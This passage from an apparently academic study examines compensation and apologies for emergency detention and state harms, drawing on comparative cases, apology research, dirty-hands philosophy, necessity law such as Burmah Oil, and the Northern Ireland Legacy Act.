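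| South Korea, martial law of 2024 | No known payment; first judgment in under 8 months | The Constitutional Court and other courts | The courts did, but the former president does not | 100,000 won (about $72), subject to appeal | Everyone who has not won a suit | Criminal trials of the former president |
| United States, health emergencies | About 2 for a claim that needed medical review | Officials who run the programme | No, and payment does not require it | Median of about $4,200 for COVID-19 claims | Most claimants, usually for lateness or missing records | None |

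Compensation amounts follow budgets and bargaining power more closely than how much the victims suffered. A Kenyan torture victim in the 2013 settlement received about as much, in dollars, as the median American compensated by the government for an injury from a COVID-19 countermeasure.

### Delay, pressure and survivors

Most detainees waited for redress until the people who had ordered their detention were out of power, and often until those people were dead. The Seoul judgment came quickly, but Yoon had also lost office by then. Whether the leader has left office may therefore matter more than how much time has passed, but it is not enough by itself. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the internees waited another 45 years for their payments of $20,000 each.

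*Processing Cultural Trauma* (Nagata, Kim and Nguyen, 2015) explains that some of that delay came from the victims' own silence. For more than thirty years, many former internees hardly spoke of the camps, even to their children, and some blamed themselves for what had happened. Their children, who had grown up with the civil rights and Black Power movements, were more willing to complain. African American leaders helped indirectly in the late 1960s by campaigning to repeal the Cold War detention law, which they feared the government would use against protesters. In several surveys, about 80 per cent of Japanese Americans supported seeking reparations. Opponents worried about a backlash or thought money would trivialize what they had endured.

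Organised pressure came before every large group payment in the table. The American health programme and Canada's compensation clause differ because an injured person can apply without joining a movement, but few people have received money under the programme and perhaps none under the clause. Organised pressure also often fails, as it did for the 40,000 Kenyans in the second action and for South Africans outside the closed list.

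Few cases other than the two North American settlements limited redress to survivors. South Africa let relatives claim, heirs joined the South Korean suit that succeeded in 2022, and the American health programme pays death benefits. The rules probably differ because the payments had different purposes. Congress and the Canadian government attached a payment to an apology, which they could make in person only to someone living. The South African grant and the health programme partly replaced the right to sue, which often passes to the family when someone dies.

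### Payment and admitted error

Before a government paid a group for its treatment in detention, the government or an official body had usually accepted that the treatment was unnecessary, unlawful or brutal. The American commission rejected the claim of military necessity, South Korean courts voided the decrees, and Britain conceded that colonial officers had tortured people. None of these governments told detainees that it had been right to detain them but still owed them compensation. The American payments to the Aleuts are the closest case.

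Canada's clause and the two American vaccine programmes are the real exceptions. They are no-fault schemes, so a government can pay under them and still maintain that it acted correctly. Only the vaccine programmes have a record of such payments, and these are for bodily injury, not lost liberty.

States seem more willing to pay compensation when they are not at fault if they have taken property or services than if they have detained someone. Canada's War Measures Act and South Korea's Martial Law Act both provided compensation for lost property but not for detention, and in 2022 Canada promised to pay tow-truck operators the market rate. This may be because the value of a burned barn can be estimated, and paying for it does not imply that anyone suspected the wrong person. Paying a harmless detainee comes closer to admitting that mistake, even if the detention was reasonable.

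Redress has mostly followed admitted error. Governments may be unwilling to acknowledge justified wrongs, or there may have been few to acknowledge because most of the detention in these cases was abuse. The arrests of the 435 people whom police released without charge in October 1970 could have helped show which explanation is right, since some may have been reasonable guesses. But Quebec agreed to compensate only people whom police had arrested unjustly.

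When payment depends on an admission of wrongdoing, officials have a reason to defend a measure for as long as they can, which may account for some of the delay in redress. Britain avoided this problem in 2013 by paying without accepting liability, but this meant giving no clear apology.

### Official apologies across countries

Official apologies have become common. In *Examining the 'age of apology'*, Zoodsma and Schaafsma (2022) counted 329 for human rights violations, from 74 countries. The numbers have risen since the end of the Cold War, and faster in the last twenty years. Most came from countries that were, or were becoming, liberal democracies. The average apology came more than a generation after the harm, so the long waits in the table are fairly ordinary. Counts depend heavily on the definition. *Political Apologies*, a working list by the political scientist Graham Dodds, has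 823 entries, but it uses looser criteria and includes related events.

Many apologies are incomplete. In *These Are Not Just Words*, Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues coded the texts of 203 apologies from 50 countries for elements such as promises of reparation and non-repetition. Most texts had only some of these elements.

*Meaningless Gestures or Pathway to Healing and Reconciliation?*, by Sagherian-Dickey, Schaafsma and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how victims receive real apologies. It covers apologies for three massacres by a state's own forces: on Jeju Island in South Korea from 1947 to 1954, in Derry on Bloody Sunday in 1972, and at El Mozote in El Salvador in 1981. In 2019 local assistants showed part of the apology to people in the affected communities and elsewhere in the same country, and asked them to rate it on five-point scales. The project collected 1,011 questionnaires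 and 127 interviews, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 4* in CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

People in all three countries rated the apology higher for importance than for sincerity or for its power to heal. Victim communities did not react alike, however. These are the estimated differences between victim and other communities, after allowing for age, sex and education:

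| | Importance of the apology | Sincerity of the apology |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | +0.78 | +1.17 |
| South Korea | no clear difference | +0.29 |
| United Kingdom | +0.55 | −0.31 |

People in Derry thought David Cameron's apology was more important than people in England did, but less sincere. Trust seems to explain much of the difference in perceived sincerity. Once the researchers allowed for trust in institutions and in the leader who apologised, this gap was no longer statistically significant in the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it shrank in El Salvador. El Salvador's president came from the party that had fought the army responsible for the massacre, which must have made him easier to believe. The apology itself may also have raised people's trust in him. The samples were not random, because the research assistants found respondents through personal contacts.

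In 2010 Cameron told Parliament that soldiers had "acted wrongly" in Derry and that he was "deeply sorry" on behalf of the government and the country. Three years later his foreign secretary expressed only regret to the Kenyans. The Derry killings happened inside the United Kingdom and left 14 dead, whereas a full apology to Kenya might have encouraged claims from several other former colonies.

An apology can also disappoint later. Zoodsma told Univers, in *The impact of political apologies*, that victims usually see an apology as the start of a process leading to reparations or prosecutions, while everyone else sees it as the end. New Zealand may be an example. Its government apologised in 2024 to people abused in care, and two years later the academic Stephen Winter complained that redress was still being decided by "the offender" (Lenati, 2026, *Redress still being decided "by the offender",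 says academic*). The same objection applies to Canada's clause, which leaves the first decision to a minister.

### What apology and payment add to each other

In the American and Canadian settlements everyone received both an apology and money, so the results don't show which of the two helped. A survey of 520 former internees by Nagata and colleagues could not separate the effects of the apology and the money either. On a scale from 1 (no relief) to 7 (a great deal), respondents gave redress an average of 5.18 for increasing their faith in the government, 3.34 for relieving negative feelings about the camps and 3.27 for relieving physical suffering. The researchers found respondents through camp reunion lists, which probably missed some of the angriest people.

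Experiments can separate the effects of apology and reparation. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to judge the responses of well-known people after an act of prejudice. In one story, a musician who has underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff apologises, makes up the lost wages, does both or does neither. In the first of three studies, 100 people each read 16 such stories. Apology improved their ratings with an effect size of 0.65, and reparation with an effect size of 0.97. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

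The effects of apology and reparation overlapped. On the study's averages, an apology alone raised ratings by about 1.3 points over doing nothing, reparation alone by 1.7, and both together by 2.2. Adding an apology to reparation therefore raised ratings by only about half a point, and in some of the later tests it didn't raise them at all.

Ohtsubo (2020), in *Does Financial Compensation Need to Be Accompanied by Verbal Apologies?*, got a very different result for payment alone. He asked 1,600 Japanese adults to imagine that Japan would share control of some disputed islands with South Korea. In some versions South Korea apologised, paid one trillion yen, or did both. Participants' reactions, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged:

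| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Apology | 30.4 | 34.0 |

Payment without an apology scored lowest, although the difference between that and no offer could be due to chance. Payment seemed to help only when it came with an apology. All the effects were small, and the best offer scored only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than no offer.

The experiments probably disagree because the money meant different things. The musician was returning wages she owed, whereas South Korea seemed to be buying Japan's consent over territory. If so, a state can repay a detainee's lost earnings without much ceremony, but money for torture or for years in a camp is more likely to look like a purchase unless the state also admits what it did. That would fit the refusals of money from Japan's Asian Women's Fund. This is still a guess, because neither experiment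 involved victims of a state: Szanton's participants were bystanders judging individuals, and Ohtsubo's were citizens judging a deal over uninhabited rocks.

### The missing cases

In all six cases somebody won redress, or at least a legal way to seek it. Many other states have declared emergencies, harmed people and offered no redress, as Ireland did with Lawless. In December 1948, six months into an emergency in colonial Malaya, British troops killed 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali. The families campaigned for decades, but in 2015 the UK Supreme Court rejected their demand for a public inquiry, and Britain has not compensated them.

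Leaving out cases where victims failed to get redress distorts any conclusion about what brings it. Suppose victims campaign for redress after 60 emergencies and succeed in six. Someone who studied only those six would find a campaign behind every success and might conclude that campaigning works, even though nine in ten campaigns failed. The six cases can show that a certain kind of redress is possible and how it worked, but not how likely it is.

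The databases of apologies have the same gap, because they list the apologies governments made but not those they refused to make. Roughly 120 members of the United Nations do not appear in Zoodsma and Schaafsma's count, though they very probably have wrongs to apologise for. Public opinion may partly explain their absence. A survey of 11,023 people in 33 countries, *Global perceptions of state apologies for human rights violations* (2024), found that people thought such apologies reasonably important but were less keen on their own country making one. This difference was larger in countries that had strong norms of honour and in those that saw themselves more as victims than as perpetrators.

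Governments also choose when to apologise. *Apology Diplomacy*, a study of how apologies affect a country's image abroad, warns that states may apologise mainly when they expect to gain a lot, which would make apologies look more effective than they are. Apologies also tend to coincide with events such as a transition to democracy. For South Africans who trusted the state more after 1994, the transition was a better reason than a reparations grant of 30,000 rand. Nobles (2008) has a better design for addressing these problems because she asks why governments in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States refused apologies as well as why they made them, but all four countries are rich democracies with much in common.

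The choice of cases may also underrepresent payments for justified measures, which rarely appear in histories of redress because they seldom involve a scandal, a commission or an apology. Britain compensates farmers when officials slaughter healthy animals to stop foot-and-mouth disease, and the payment is not treated as an admission of error. Germany's infection law replaces lost earnings for people whom officials quarantine, including those who turn out to be healthy.

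## Whether a justified emergency measure leaves a debt to its victims

Governments that pay for slaughtered healthy cattle, or for wages lost in quarantine, may do so only because farmers and patients would otherwise hide the disease. Such payments therefore do not show that a state owes anything to people it has harmed for good reason. Many writers on dirty hands assume that it owes them something, but give the point only a few sentences. Christina Nick has argued for it at length. She defends apologies for justified wrongs in *Official apologies as reparations for dirty hands* (2022), and answers objections to owing the victims anything in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?* (2025).

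### The cover-up after the Claudy bombing

On 31 July 1972 three car bombs killed nine people, including three children, in the village of Claudy in Northern Ireland. Several police reports alleged that a Catholic priest, James Chesney, had been involved as a senior local member of the IRA. In 2010 the Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police there, found that three men had conspired to cover this up: William Whitelaw, the British minister for Northern Ireland, Cardinal William Conway, and the chief constable, Sir Graham Shillington. The police never questioned Chesney, and the three men agreed that he would move quietly to the Republic of Ireland, where he worked in parishes until he died in 1980.

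Britain was interning suspects without trial in Northern Ireland at the time, so officials had the power to detain Chesney but chose not to. Their decision harmed the survivors and the bereaved, who lost the chance to see a suspect answer for the attack. The Ombudsman accepted that arresting a priest might well have worsened the violence, in a year when the conflict killed almost 500 people. Nick treats the case as a conflict between preventing deaths and doing justice, and assumes for the sake of argument that officials did face this choice.

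That assumption is doubtful. The Ombudsman also thought that failing to investigate a suspected terrorist could have had serious consequences, and concluded that the police had failed the victims. Perhaps officers could have questioned Chesney discreetly. But Nick's argument depends only on the conditional claim that if the cover-up was the best available option, the state still owed the families something.

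The families received little. In 2010 Whitelaw's successor, Owen Paterson, said he was "profoundly sorry" that nobody had properly investigated Chesney, but the government refused to reopen the investigation. After a long legal battle, the police and the government paid the families a confidential settlement without admitting liability. Nick doubts that Paterson's statement counts as an apology, because Paterson did not clearly accept responsibility for Whitelaw's part.

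### Owing without being to blame

Neil Levy's argument against punishing officials with dirty hands is also the most obvious argument against making them compensate their victims. Levy holds that people are to blame only if they could have avoided blame by acting differently. An official with dirty hands could not, since every option violates some important duty, so the official does wrong without being to blame. Levy himself thinks society should compensate the victims if it can, but a sceptic could ask why anyone should have to repair a wrong for which they are not to blame.

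Nick answers with the idea of outcome responsibility, meaning responsibility for the foreseeable results of one's act, whether or not one is to blame. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré illustrated it with football. If a player mishits a shot and the wind carries the ball into the net, the player gets the goal, although nobody praises the shot. The political philosopher David Miller applies the idea to repair. If someone walking carefully stumbles and knocks a stranger down, everyone nearby should help, but the person who stumbled has the primary duty. Officials are more closely linked to the harm they cause than the person who stumbled, because they foresee it and go ahead, as when a minister interns a hundred suspects knowing that some of them are harmless.

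Outcome responsibility alone covers too much. A government that reroutes a road can foresee that a café on the old route will close, yet few people think it owes the owner anything. The difference seems to be that the owner had no right to passing traffic, whereas the detainee had a right to liberty. The debt therefore depends on Eggert's claim that a right survives when someone justifiably overrides it. Bazargan-Forward (2026) makes the same connection in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, where the reason to compensate a bystander whose arm is broken in a justified attack is that she still had a right not to be harmed. Examples about footballers and pavements will not persuade anyone who thinks that a justified detention takes nothing the detainee had a right to.

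Nick also argues, more ambitiously, that the official did act voluntarily and so may be fully responsible. On a common view, which Serena Olsaretti defends, people act involuntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. Alan Wertheimer objects that a patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative either, yet doctors rightly treat the patient's consent as voluntary. He concludes that whether a choice is voluntary depends partly on whether there are good moral reasons to call it so. Nick thinks there are such reasons in the case of officials, because these decisions help determine who they become. She admits that this account is controversial, and it looks like choosing a definition to suit the conclusion. The debt does not depend on this account, since outcome responsibility is enough if the right survives.

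An official who acted voluntarily and chose well also seems to deserve praise, which seems at odds with having to pay damages. Nick replies that public praise would show disregard for the victims, and that having to repair the harm keeps officials reluctant to do such things again. The second reply is weak when a state pays decades later. All three men behind the Claudy cover-up were dead by 2010, so the payments could deter only their successors.

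### Whether an explanation is enough

The philosopher Phillip Montague thinks that someone who justifiably infringes a right may owe no more than an explanation. His example is a person who arrives late to meet a friend after stopping to help at an accident. Once the friend knows why, nothing more is owed. Nick answers that missing an appointment is minor, whereas dirty hands involve serious harm. Malkopoulou and Dhar (2023) indirectly support this reply in *Beyond right and wrong*, where they argue that how excusable a dirty act is depends partly on how severe the harm is, so conclusions from mild examples may not apply to grave ones.

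Small losses can leave a debt too, so severity cannot be the whole answer. If the friend had bought two theatre tickets that went to waste, an explanation would probably not be enough. In a clearer example, which Joel Feinberg gave in 1978, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker has an excellent explanation, but almost everyone thinks the hiker should pay for the food, the window and the furniture. The debt seems to arise because the hiker escaped a loss by moving part of it onto someone else.

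Bazargan-Forward argues that failing to pay compensation can undermine the justification itself. An attack is justified only if it is necessary, meaning that no less harmful option would do as well. Attacking and then compensating an injured bystander harms her less than attacking and leaving her with nothing. An attacker who could have compensated her but did not has therefore taken the more harmful option, and the attack fails the necessity test. Bazargan-Forward compares this to eating in a restaurant, which is permissible only if one pays afterwards. The wrong lies in the combination of eating and not paying, so it would be arbitrary to locate it only in the leaving.

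The same reasoning applies to detention. A threat to the life of the nation may require a government to lock up a harmless suspect, but it rarely requires the government to refuse to compensate him for lost wages once the danger has passed. However, the argument does not prove that the debt exists. Bazargan-Forward discounts the cost of paying on the ground that the payer owes the money, which Montague would deny. But if the argument is right, a government that accepts the debt and then ignores it can no longer defend the original measure as necessary.

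### Who should pay

Even if the victim has a claim, it may not be against the officials or their institution. Jeff McMahan, Lisa Hecht and Eggert have argued that those who benefit should pay. Suppose someone breaks into a neighbour's house and takes medicine to save a third person's life. The patient seems a better choice to repay the neighbour than the rescuer, who gained nothing. Nick finds this plausible but thinks public officials are different, because they took the job knowing it would involve such choices and have real discretion in making them. If they have since died or left office, Nick thinks their institution should usually pay.

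When a state causes the harm, the same treasury usually pays under both views, because the taxpayers who fund the payment are roughly the people the measure protected. The views give different answers when the people protected live elsewhere. Bazargan-Forward imagines an American attack on terrorists in Iraq who would otherwise have bombed Paris, and thinks France would owe the injured bystanders something only if it had wanted the help. The views also differ when a new state takes over an old one's debts. Under McCombe's 2011 ruling, claims against the colonial government of Kenya passed to independent Kenya, whose people had more often been that government's victims than its beneficiaries.

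Ideally whoever created the danger would pay, but bombers are often dead, unknown or penniless. Bazargan-Forward considers the view that everyone should then share the cost, as with other bad luck. If nobody could make the rest of society contribute, the defender and the injured bystander might have to split the loss. A state can make others contribute by taxing them, so it could not use this argument to halve a detainee's award.

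### Necessity in the courts

A real case from Minnesota closely resembles Feinberg's cabin. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) the state's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately used the dock to save a more valuable ship. Two judges dissented, reasoning that a dock owner accepts the risk of storms.

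American courts are often less willing to award compensation when property is destroyed for the public's benefit. In 1849 John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, blew up a house to stop a fire from spreading. California's supreme court held in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) that he owed the owner nothing, even for goods the owner might have had time to save. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the US Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots in Manila that the army had destroyed as Japanese troops approached, although the army had paid for the fuel.

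It is odd that someone who damages a dock to save a ship has to pay, while a city that destroys a house to save thousands of people may not have to. This is partly because the house would probably have burned anyway and the depots would have fallen to the enemy, so the owners lost little. That reasoning does not apply to a harmless detainee, who would otherwise have been at home. Another reason for the rule is that officials might hesitate in an emergency if they feared being sued. But this justifies protecting the officials, as Canada's Emergencies Act does, without justifying an exemption for the state itself.

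Police in Minneapolis fired tear gas and stun grenades into Harriet Wegner's house to catch a suspect who had run inside. In 1991, Minnesota's supreme court held that the officers were not liable, but that the state constitution required the city to compensate her, because one innocent homeowner should not bear the whole cost of protecting the public. Several federal appeals courts have since rejected similar claims under the US Constitution.

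German law comes closer to covering the harmless detainee. Under a principle that goes back to a Prussian code of 1794, the state must compensate people whom it forces to make a special sacrifice for the common good. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man whom police had injured while restraining him during a search for a gunman. The police had acted lawfully, but the man had nothing to do with the shooting. The court held that compensation for such a sacrifice can cover pain and suffering as well as financial loss.

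International law leaves the matter open. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 let a state plead necessity if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Article 27 adds that the plea does not settle "the question of compensation for any material loss". Arbitrators disagreed about whether compensation was due after Argentina declared an economic emergency in January 2002 and stopped gas companies from charging rates linked to the dollar. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), a tribunal rejected the plea of necessity but said that Argentina would have owed compensation even if the plea had succeeded. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted the plea for a period of about seventeen months and held that the investors had to bear their own losses for that time.

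Even on the more generous reading, Article 27 mentions only material loss, which the Commission meant to be narrower than damage in general. A gas company can calculate its material loss, but someone who spent five months in a cell might be able to claim only for lost wages and not for the detention itself.

### Apologising for what one would do again

Officials who acted for the best may also want to apologise, but they cannot sincerely promise to act differently next time. Nick discusses this problem using another case from Northern Ireland. In June 1994 loyalist gunmen killed six men watching a football match in a bar in Loughinisland. A later Ombudsman's report found that there had been collusion, that one suspect was a police informant, and that a wish to protect informants may have undermined the investigation. It also accepted that informants had saved many lives. If so, the police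 might well do the same again.

Saying that you would do the same again normally ruins an apology. Nick imagines a cyclist who crashes into a pedestrian, spills her coffee, says sorry, and adds that he would do the same again. Nobody would think he meant the apology, because his refusal to change suggests that he does not care about the harm. Nick argues that this inference fails in a dirty-hands case, because an official can care a great deal about the victims and still believe that the same emergency would call for the same act. She calls this attitude "remorse without repudiation", a term from a 1967 article by D. Z. Phillips and H. S. Price.

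It might be simpler for the official to express regret and pay compensation, without apologising. Nick thinks regret is too weak a response to a genuine wrong. Nick's reply will satisfy only those who already accept that a justified act can be wrong, so it does not answer a critic like Kai Nielsen.

Victims also cannot see remorse, so Nick suggests that the official explain the choice in detail to show them how rarely it would arise. A state can also try to make such choices rarer. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to avoid moral dilemmas. Even if a government cannot promise never to intern anyone again, it can promise prompt review by a judge, so that it holds fewer harmless people, and for less time. This promise gives a guarantee of non-repetition some content even when the wrong was justified.

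Richard Bellamy thinks politicians should sometimes hide their dirty hands to protect public faith in democracy, which would leave the victims with no apology. Nick would generally allow secrecy only while disclosure would defeat the purpose of the original act. In Northern Ireland, that reason for secrecy had probably gone soon after the 1998 peace agreement, when Whitelaw and Shillington were still alive and could have apologised themselves. The Ombudsman's report came twelve years after the agreement, and on Nick's view, keeping the secret longer than necessary wronged the families again.

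### Whether payment discharges the remainder

Even if Gerard Lawless was harmless, it is not obvious that Ireland would still have owed him anything after paying his lost wages and a generous sum for his five months in detention. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, reports Gerald Gaus's view that compensation can restore the moral balance only where the infringement of a right was justified. A thief who replaces a stolen bicycle has still treated its owner with contempt, which the new bicycle does not repair. An official who detains someone reluctantly and for good reason may have shown no contempt, so perhaps only the loss needs repair.

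This seems right about Feinberg's hiker, who has little reason to feel guilty after replacing the window and the furniture, but it is less convincing for detention. By Robert Nozick's test, compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the harm had not happened, and enough money might have done that for Lawless. But Bazargan-Forward points out that people have a right to choose between being left alone and being harmed and then paid, even if they would be indifferent between the two. Losing that choice is a large part of being detained, and later payment cannot restore it.

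Lisa Tessman, a philosopher at Binghamton University, explains more generally why money cannot make up for some losses. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), published on the Blog of the APA, she writes that when two non-negotiable requirements conflict, the one a person overrides remains in effect. In a later paper, which Nick quotes, she writes that nothing could then "substitute or compensate for the sacrificed value". If Tessman and de Wijze are right, payment can never discharge a moral remainder, because a loss that money fully makes up for leaves no remainder. Most emergency measures cause both kinds of loss. For example, a detained father loses wages, which the state can repay, but also misses his daughter's first steps.

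Nikolas Kirby doubts that outcome responsibility is enough to give the payer dirty hands. Kirby holds that having dirty hands means owning the action, "not merely owning the consequences", and outcome responsibility establishes only the latter. An insurance company also takes on the consequences of an accident, and nobody thinks it has dirty hands. The "condolence payments" that the United States has made to some foreign civilians harmed by its forces are rather similar. According to Bazargan-Forward, the government calls them expressions of sympathy that acknowledge no responsibility, and uses them partly to keep local people friendly. Most civilians harmed by American aircraft in places with few American ground troops received nothing. Pakistan's government offered money to some victims of American drone strikes, and one bereaved father said, "I don't want to sell my son."

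Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can itself be an apology, even without words. A child who has broken an antique gramophone and offers the owner a whole collection of seashells has repaired almost none of the damage but has plainly shown remorse. Hayenhjelm thinks that generosity, effort and an understanding of the victim's loss may all help make compensation an apology. Generosity is hard for a state to show, because the money comes from taxpayers and no official makes a personal sacrifice. But a state can show effort and understanding in the way it pays. The American redress office searched old camp records for survivors and paid the oldest first, whereas the Claudy families had to go to court.

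Walker's account helps to explain why the manner of payment matters. Drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she contrasts answering to people for one's conduct with merely controlling or managing them. A state that detains a harmless man for the safety of others is managing him, even if it is right to do so. It treats him again as someone to whom officials must answer when it gives him a truthful explanation, a hearing and an enforceable claim. Montague was therefore right that victims need an explanation, but an explanation does not replace the rest of the repair. Walker writes about wrongful treatment, but her point seems to apply to justified measures too, because an official who has a good answer still has to give it to the person affected.

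A state can therefore express much of the remainder through redress. It can acknowledge that it overrode the victim's right, apologize for the act as well as its consequences, and compensate for losses that can be measured in money. It cannot give back the months or the choice that the victim lost, or make the officials responsible for the decision feel remorse. The Claudy families wanted justice for the bombing, and no one can try Chesney now. The settlement may have ended their legal claims against the government and the police, but they still have good reason to resent the cover-up, even if it saved lives.

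## Whether a promise of redress can bind a later government

In July 1957, before it detained anyone, the Irish government could have promised a fixed sum for each week that a harmless person spent in custody, and ministers might have meant it. Keeping the promise would have been harder a few years later, when the danger had passed and other ministers had to find the money for people like Gerard Lawless.

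### Time inconsistency and self-binding

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when a government's best choice is to announce it but later to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government promises inventors a patent monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if everyone could copy it.

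A promise of redress can help a government get emergency powers through parliament and persuade people to cooperate. After the emergency, the detainees have already been held, and paying them is only a cost to the government.

Governments mostly honour patents because inventors would otherwise stop investing. Detainees have no similar leverage over a government, since they cannot refuse to be detained again. Vaccine manufacturers do have leverage because they can refuse to supply the next vaccine, which probably helps to explain why Congress made their immunity in 2005 so much more secure than the compensation for people their products injured.

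In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to illustrate self-binding, in which people protect themselves against their own later choices. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. This worked because the crew had wax in their ears and ignored his orders to untie him.

A parliament has no equivalent of the crew that kept Ulysses tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely withdrew his earlier comparison between Ulysses and the makers of constitutions. He had come to think that constitution-makers usually want to bind other people, such as their opponents and successors. He also pointed out that a society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, except perhaps international institutions.

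Later voters can fairly ask why an earlier parliament should decide how they spend their taxes. A promise of redress is easier to defend against this objection than most binding rules, because it determines only who bears the loss and leaves later ministers free to detain anyone they could lawfully have detained without it.

### What an unreliable promise costs

Suppose a government is about to detain 10,000 people and has promised each of them $50,000, adjusted for inflation. If payment is certain and prompt, the detention will cost $500 million in compensation.

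Now suppose ministers think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the state will ever pay. If it does, it will pay after 40 years, and only the 60 per cent of detainees who are still alive. The doubt reduces the expected payment to $50 million, and the deaths reduce it to $30 million. At 3 per cent interest, the government could cover that by setting aside about $9 million today:

$500 million × 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ 1.03⁴⁰ ≈ $9.2 million

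The detainees lose as much as before, but the government's expected cost is 98 per cent lower. Most of the reduction comes from doubt about whether a later government will pay, since a certain payment to the survivors after 40 years would still have a present value of $92 million.

The difference could change whether the government reviews cases before making arrests. Suppose reviewing every case would cost $5,000 per person, or $50 million in total, and would show that 6,000 of the suspects are harmless. If payment is certain and prompt, the review saves $300 million in compensation. Under the unreliable promise, it saves about $5.5 million, so a budget official would advise against it.

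All these figures are invented, although the long delay and the restriction to survivors resemble those in the American and Canadian settlements. The 10 per cent is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has counted the emergencies after which states paid nothing.

### Burmah Oil

A promise of redress is especially hard to make binding in Britain, because Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority. Parliament has twice acted against people after a court ruling opened the way to compensation for emergency measures.

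In the spring of 1942, as Japanese forces advanced through Burma, then a British colony, the British commander ordered oil installations near Rangoon destroyed to keep them out of enemy hands. According to a summary of *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, this happened the day before the Japanese occupied the city.

According to Hansard's *War Damage Bill*, the record of a later parliamentary debate, Burma became independent after the war and refused to set up a compensation scheme. Britain eventually paid £10 million to companies with losses there, of which Burmah Oil received about £4.75 million. Officials described the money as rehabilitation, told the companies to expect no more, and did not ask them to give up their legal claims.

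Burmah Oil lost in the Burmese courts in 1960 and sued in Scotland at the end of 1961, just within the 20-year Scottish time limit. The government wrote to warn the claimants that it would introduce legislation to defeat their claims if they won. On 21 April 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the company by three votes to two. The majority held that the state had acted lawfully but owed compensation for property it had deliberately destroyed to keep it from the enemy, though not for damage done in battle.

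The court decided only this point of law and awarded no money. Burmah Oil's companies were claiming more than £31 million before interest, and eight other claimants wanted about £8 million. In October 1964 a Labour government replaced the Conservative one that had sent the warning, but the new government acted on it. The War Damage Act 1965 abolished the right to compensation for property lawfully destroyed in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act".

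The House of Lords, sitting as a legislative chamber, had tried to remove the words that made the Act retrospective. Lord Slim, who had commanded troops in the retreat from Burma, was among the critics and objected to overriding the courts. In May 1965 a Treasury minister, Niall MacDermot, persuaded the Commons to put the words back (Hansard, 1965).

MacDermot's best argument was about fairness to other victims of the war. Under the ruling, a factory owner would get full compensation if the army blew up the factory before the enemy arrived, but nothing if the army shelled it a day later with the enemy inside. War widows had to manage on modest pensions, and he could not see why an oil company's shareholders should come before them.

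MacDermot also argued that the usual objection to retrospective laws, that people have relied on the law as it stood, did not apply to the Act. Burmah Oil had not relied on being paid when it let the army blow up its property. That is true, but the same argument would justify cancelling almost any redress for emergency measures, because the victims hardly ever choose what happens to them. He took the principle from *Phillips v. Eyre* (1870), in which the judges upheld a law protecting a governor of Jamaica from lawsuits over his brutal suppression of a rebellion under martial law.

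Parliament could have treated victims equally without leaving some of them with no claim. The Indemnity Act of 1920, passed after the First World War, also cancelled lawsuits retrospectively, but it set up a statutory compensation scheme for losses in the United Kingdom. The 1965 Act abolished claims without providing any substitute, so Burmah Oil received nothing beyond the £4.75 million it already had.

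### Internment in Northern Ireland

Britain had promised nothing beforehand to Burmah Oil or to the people it interned in Northern Ireland, who numbered about 2,000 according to New Law Journal's *Adams has Maze convictions quashed*. The internees' claims rested on the general law, which gives people a remedy when the state detains them unlawfully.

In July 1973 a junior minister signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. A commissioner reviewed the case and decided to keep him in detention. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts sentenced him to a total of four and a half years for the attempts.

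The legislation allowed an order where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this meant the secretary of state in person. When Adams's order was made, that was William Whitelaw, who had taken part in the Claudy cover-up a year earlier. Nothing showed that Whitelaw had considered Adams's case, so the order was invalid, and the court quashed the convictions.

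The government had relied on the *Carltona* principle, a 1943 rule that ministers need not personally take every decision the law assigns to them, because public business would otherwise be impossible. The judges accepted the principle in general but thought the wording of this law excluded it. They also noted that Merlyn Rees, who became secretary of state in March 1974, had managed to consider every order himself.

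Adams applied for compensation. Officials refused, and he successfully challenged the refusal, according to The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025). Hundreds of other former internees could have made similar claims. Parliament blocked these claims with sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, usually called the Legacy Act. The sections declared the orders valid after all and barred lawsuits and applications for compensation. Labour, then in opposition, supported the sections.

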